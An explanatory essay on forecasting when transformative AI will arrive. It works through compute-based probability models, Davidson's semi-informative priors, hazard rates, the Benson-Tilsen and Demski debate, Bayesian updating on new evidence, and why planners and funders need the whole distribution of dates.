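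Even good short-run accuracy doesn't show which forecasters are right about the 2030s. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Long-range forecasts also change a lot. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The AI Futures Project repeatedly moved its median dates earlier in 2026.

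In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. Todd found that the developments company leaders predicted took one to three times as long as they said. Applying that range to Anthropic's forecast, made about 22 months ahead, gives a date between early 2027 and autumn 2030, though Todd's range comes from much shorter forecasts.

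## How to turn uncertainty about compute into probabilities for dates

In this section, "the breakthrough" means AI that carries out month-long projects, including messy ones, as well as human experts do. A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute it needs can still put probabilities on dates. The forecaster spreads probability over the possible amounts, forecasts how fast effective compute will grow, and sets aside some probability for the case where no amount is enough without a new idea. The inputs below are illustrative.

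### A worked example

Suppose there is an 85% chance that AI built with present methods will master long-range reasoning and agentic work, given enough effective compute. Assume the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the level at the end of 2026. In the other 15% of cases, a new idea is needed. Assume researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year, and that AI reaches the milestone as soon as they do.

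Effective compute grows by 1.4 OOMs a year, or 25-fold, until the end of 2030. Compute growing 4.2-fold and algorithms improving sixfold would produce that rate. From 2031 it grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, or fivefold, because spending can't keep rising as fast. After t years:

chance of a breakthrough = 0.85 × (OOMs gained / 10) + 0.15 × (1 − 0.95^t)

Four years at 1.4 OOMs a year is 5.6 OOMs, so by the end of 2030 the compute term is 0.85 × 0.56 = 47.6%. The new-idea term is 0.15 × (1 − 0.95^4) = 2.8%, for a total of about 50%. If the amount needed could fall anywhere in the next 20 OOMs, the compute term drops to 23.8% and the total to about 27%.

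| By the end of | OOMs gained | Chance, 10-OOM spread | Chance, 20-OOM spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1.4 | 13% | 7% |
| 2028 | 2.8 | 25% | 13% |
| 2029 | 4.2 | 38% | 20% |
| 2030 | 5.6 | 50% | 27% |
| 2035 | 9.1 | 83% | 44% |
| 2040 | 12.6 | 93% | 61% |
| 2050 | 19.6 | 96% | 94% |

Doubling the width of the spread moves the median from the end of 2030 to 2037. Plausible changes to the growth rate matter less. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the growth of effective compute at 12-fold a year, about 1.1 OOMs. Using that rate would lower the 50% probability by the end of 2030 to 40%. Starting the slowdown two years earlier would lower it to 38%.

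### Before 2030 or much later?

80,000 Hours argues that we will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see AI progress slow significantly, because neither compute nor the research workforce can keep growing at current rates. A reader could easily infer the stronger claim that the breakthrough will come either before 2030 or much later.

The worked example doesn't support the stronger claim. With the 10-OOM spread, the chance is 38% before 2030, 55% from 2030 to 2040 and only 7% after that. With the 20-OOM spread, the figures are 20%, 41% and 39%. The slowdown roughly halves the probability per year as seen from today, from 12.5 percentage points in 2030 to 6.6 in 2031. But even at half the speed, compute growth crosses much of the range in ten years. 80,000 Hours itself very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else,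 so its own estimates include a substantial chance of arrival in the early 2030s.

People who reach 2031 without a breakthrough will care instead about the hazard rate, which is the chance that the breakthrough comes in a given year if it hasn't come earlier. In the 10-OOM example, there is a 62.2% chance that the breakthrough hasn't come before 2030 begins, so the hazard rate for that year is 12.5 / 62.2 = 20%. For 2031 it is 6.6 / 49.6 = 13%. It then climbs, passing its 2030 level in 2034 and reaching 38% in 2036, because the probability is spread evenly over a finite range and each OOM that fails makes the remaining ones more likely.

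We can instead assume a constant hazard per OOM, setting aside the 15% for a new idea and giving each OOM a 13.6% chance of being enough, given that the earlier ones weren't. Like the even spread, this gives a 56% chance by the end of 2030. The difference is that the yearly hazard drops from 19% to 10% when compute growth slows, and stays at 10% for as long as the slower growth lasts.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski expects the yearly chance to fall even more sharply after 2030, partly because investment can't keep growing and partly because failure by then would be some evidence against deep learning. The second reason requires a prior in which failure makes the remaining task look harder.

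### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out such a prior. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

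He started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If the sun has risen on all N days so far, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

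Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p, that the forecaster chooses. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

1 / (n + 1/p)

Setting p = 1/300 is like having already seen 300 attempts, one of which succeeded. Each real failure adds one attempt to the total, so after 64 failures the chance is 1/364 a year, or about 4% by 2036. Davidson thought p should lie between 1/1000 and 1/100, partly because 11 ambitious research goals took a median of 75 years to achieve, but he considered all his arguments for this range fairly weak.

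The 64 failures only lower the chance here from 1/300 to 1/364. A very low forecast therefore has to come from believing at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, not from the field's long record of failure.

The formula can also count trials by growth in compute instead of by years. When Davidson counted a new trial each time the largest training run grew by 1%, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. Compute was growing fast, so many more trials would fit into those years.

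One of Davidson's compute-based versions assumes no chance of success below 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a brain performs in two weeks, and a 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation performed over evolution. If each order of magnitude is a trial, p is 1/21. If the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, eight trials have failed.

| What counts as a trial | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2030 | The same, if compute grows half as fast |
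| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year, p = 1/300 | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |
| One OOM of effective compute, p = 1/21 | 5% | 17% | 9% |

A slowdown in compute nearly halves the chance of success if each order of magnitude of compute counts as a trial, but makes no difference if each year does. Anyone who expects a "2030 or later" effect is therefore assuming that compute, or something that grows with it, drives progress.

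Neither row is a sensible forecast for 2030, because the framework leaves out, by design, everything AI can already do. Davidson meant it as a starting point to adjust. In 2021 the main adjustment was to rule out AGI before 2025, which cut his overall estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AI's capabilities in 2026 call for a large upward adjustment.

A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a visual guide to the method, objects that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson's reply to this sort of criticism is that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a distribution over the total effort needed, and that splitting each year into months hardly changes the results if p shrinks to match. This addresses the objection about meaning but doesn't make p any easier to choose.

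The shape of the method's prior is still useful. The table below leaves out the 15% for a new idea and sets each prior to give a 56% chance by the end of 2030. Davidson's rule counts failures from the end of 2026.

| Prior over the compute needed | Hazard in 2027 | Hazard in 2030 | Hazard in 2031 | Hazard in 2035 | Chance by the end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even spread over 10 OOMs | 14% | 24% | 16% | 44% | 100% |
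| Constant hazard, 13.6% per OOM | 19% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 84% |
| Davidson's rule, 18.5% for the first OOM | 24% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 74% |

The three rows agree about 2030 but differ widely after that. If the breakthrough hasn't come by the end of 2030, the chance that it still hasn't come ten years later is 59% under Davidson's rule, 36% with a constant hazard, and zero with the even spread. So "before 2030 or much later" is a reasonable summary for someone who would take failure as a sign that the problem is very hard, but a poor one for someone who is confident of an upper limit.

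### Is an even spread justified?

Davidson thinks a forecaster should spread probability evenly across OOMs of compute only if there is an end-point, meaning an amount of compute that would very probably be enough. Without one, the chance per OOM depends on an arbitrary stopping point. In the worked example, it is 8.5% if the spread stops at 10 OOMs and half that if it stops at 20.

The obvious candidate for an upper limit is the 10^41 FLOP used by evolution, about 12 OOMs above the 2026 level. Spreading the probability over those 12 OOMs gives a 42% chance by the end of 2030. Spreading it over 20 OOMs means taking seriously the possibility that AI needs 100 million times as much compute as evolution used. The compute side of the example already assumes that no new idea is needed, so that possibility is hard to justify there.

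Benson-Tilsen doubts that evolution's compute is a safe upper limit on the compute needed. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he predicts that the first attempts to rerun evolution on a computer would produce basically nothing, because designing a world in which intelligence evolves is a hard conceptual problem. Shortcuts that save compute may also remove the paths that led to intelligence. If he is right, some of the probability near the top of the range should move to the possibility that a new idea is needed.

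A forecaster who trusts an end-point shouldn't combine it with Davidson's rule. The rule has such a long tail that leaving only a 10% chance beyond an end-point 20 OOMs away puts more than half the probability in the first three OOMs.

The spread also need not be even, because today's AI is evidence about the next OOM or two. Someone sure that the remaining weaknesses will outlast 2027 can remove the first 1.4 OOMs and spread the 85% over the rest, which gives 44% by the end of 2030. Someone impressed by the growth of time horizons might put half of the 85% in the next three OOMs, which gives 61%. Both changes are smaller than the effect of doubling the width of the spread.

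### Weighting rival models

The 85% and the 15% have to be chosen by judgment, because no formula gives them. Davidson set his weights by intuition, giving 30% each to counting trials in years, in researcher-years and in compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. Track records don't help much, because people with different long-run views have been about equally accurate on short-run questions.

Once a forecaster has chosen the weights, though, they should change in a definite way as years pass without a breakthrough. Suppose there is none by the end of 2030. Then 37.4 of the 85 points of probability on compute are left, along with 12.2 of the 15 on a new idea. The weight on a new idea has therefore risen from 15% to 25%, and after five more years without a breakthrough it would be 55%.

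Keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. In the example, averaging the two hazard rates for 2035 with the original weights gives 38%, but the correct figure is 27%. Davidson found a similar error when he gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. With fixed weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 9.5%. It fell to 5.4% when he updated the weights for the 64 years of failure, which cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%.

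The same rule applies to the width of the spread. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 10 and 20 OOMs should put the chance of success by the end of 2030 at 38%. If nobody has succeeded by then, the forecaster should shift the weights to 60% for 20 OOMs and 40% for 10. But a forecaster who chose the weights in 2026, knowing that nobody had succeeded yet, shouldn't adjust them again for failures before 2026.

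### Benson-Tilsen's case against confident short timelines

Most of the 50% in the worked example comes from an argument that Benson-Tilsen attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that AI companies are moving through the range of compute that might be enough for AGI much faster than in the past, so the chance of AGI per year is unusually high. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but denies that companies are scaling up everything AGI needs, because he thinks it also needs deep new ideas about intelligence. He argues that hiring more researchers barely speeds up those ideas, since each one depends on earlier ones and most new researchers work on variations of existing methods.

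In the debate with Demski, he argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that we have no strong evidence that we already have most of them. He concluded that we know fairly little about when AGI will come, so a forecast should spread its probability over a long period. He gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current kind of work would lead to AGI by 2030, and couldn't see what justified Demski's 60%. His median for AGI was around 2075, with a 3% to 10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years.

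In the worked example, a weight of about 7% on compute would reproduce his 4%. The table shows the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030 for some weights in between. A 1.4% yearly chance of finding the idea means a median wait of about 50 years.

| Weight on "compute suffices" | New idea at 5% a year | New idea at 1.4% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 50% | 48% |
| 50% | 37% | 31% |
| 15% | 24% | 13% |

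The argument's weak step is the inference from being uninformed to expecting long timelines. Someone who spreads probability evenly over 10 orders of magnitude of compute is also uninformed, yet gets about a 50% chance by 2030. Ignorance leads to long timelines only if we spread probability over years, or over the number of missing ideas and assume that people find them slowly. So the argument depends on the claim about ideas, and uncertainty adds no support to it.

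Demski replied that the companies had changed methods twice in a few years, first with training on human feedback and then with reasoning models. He thought they could keep making changes that large, and that AI would help them do it faster. Benson-Tilsen replied that most researchers never have the kind of idea that matters, so ten times as much spare time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas.

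Some of the evidence both men accepted is now out of date. They agreed that language models did badly on novel tasks, and Demski said that when he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually had a basic error hidden in it. In 2026 such models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Benson-Tilsen answers surprises like this with what he calls the "missing update". When a model does something impressive, he says, we should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than we thought, and partly that the task needed less intelligence than we thought. This is fair, but if we only ever drew the second conclusion, no achievement could count against his view. Poor performance on novel problems was one of his reasons for doubt, so improvement on them should count somewhat against his view. The proofs don't address his complaint that models need far more data than people do.

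### How far one surprising report should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose someone starts with Benson-Tilsen's implied 7% probability that "compute suffices", and thinks the 2026 proofs were ten times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 0.075 to 0.75, and the probability rises to 43%, which is still well below 85%.

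Most reports warrant a much smaller likelihood ratio. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled would have been fairly likely even if the breakthrough were far away, since one unusually large model could have produced much of the rise. If the finding was twice as likely if the breakthrough comes by 2030 as if it comes later, a forecaster who started at 50% should move to 67%, and one who started at 27% should move to 42%.

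METR's finding affects the estimate of how fast progress is, not how much progress is needed. If effective compute grew by 2.8 OOMs a year instead of 1.4, the chance by the end of 2030 in the 10-OOM example would be 88%. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that this doubling is real, general and lasting should raise that chance from 50% to 62%. Anyone who had already chosen 1.4 OOMs over an older figure of about 1.0 because of the recent acceleration has counted part of this evidence and should raise it less.

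Expected news should hardly move a forecast. If someone at 50% thinks there is a 60% chance of a report that would raise the forecast to 60%, the forecast has to fall to 35% if the report doesn't appear, so that the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 50%. A forecaster who moves up after every good result but never down when one fails to arrive is making a mistake, even if each step looks small.

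Surprises that share a cause, like the results of the 2022 tournament, shouldn't count as separate evidence. Greenblatt's early-2026 revision, published by Redwood Research, drew on Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2. If Anthropic and OpenAI had found similar ways to get more from reinforcement learning, the second model added little to the evidence from the first. The year's evidence was also mixed. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin cites both the surge in AI revenue and AI's continuing struggles to run a business, and still gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

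### Why planners need the whole distribution

In the 10-OOM example, the median date is the end of 2030. A government that used that date as a deadline and had its inspectors and emergency powers ready a year early, by the end of 2029, would still have a 38% chance of being too late. Having a cruder version ready by the end of 2027 would reduce that chance to 13%.

The median is just as misleading for slow projects. There is a 43% chance that the breakthrough will not have come by the end of 2031, so a research programme that produces nothing useful until then could still be useful, even though it looks pointless to someone who plans around 2030. The chance that the breakthrough is more than 20 years away is 5% with the 10-OOM spread and 19% with the 20-OOM spread. Both chances are large enough to justify some work that takes decades, especially if few others are doing it.

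Benson-Tilsen points out in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that funders can divide money badly among dates even when their shared forecast is right. If each funds only the few top-ranked projects, and the ranking favours projects that help within ten years, a project that would help in 30 years gets nothing. Researchers then stop proposing such projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support. To avoid this, funders have to look at what the others are already paying for and divide the total funding among early, middle and late dates.
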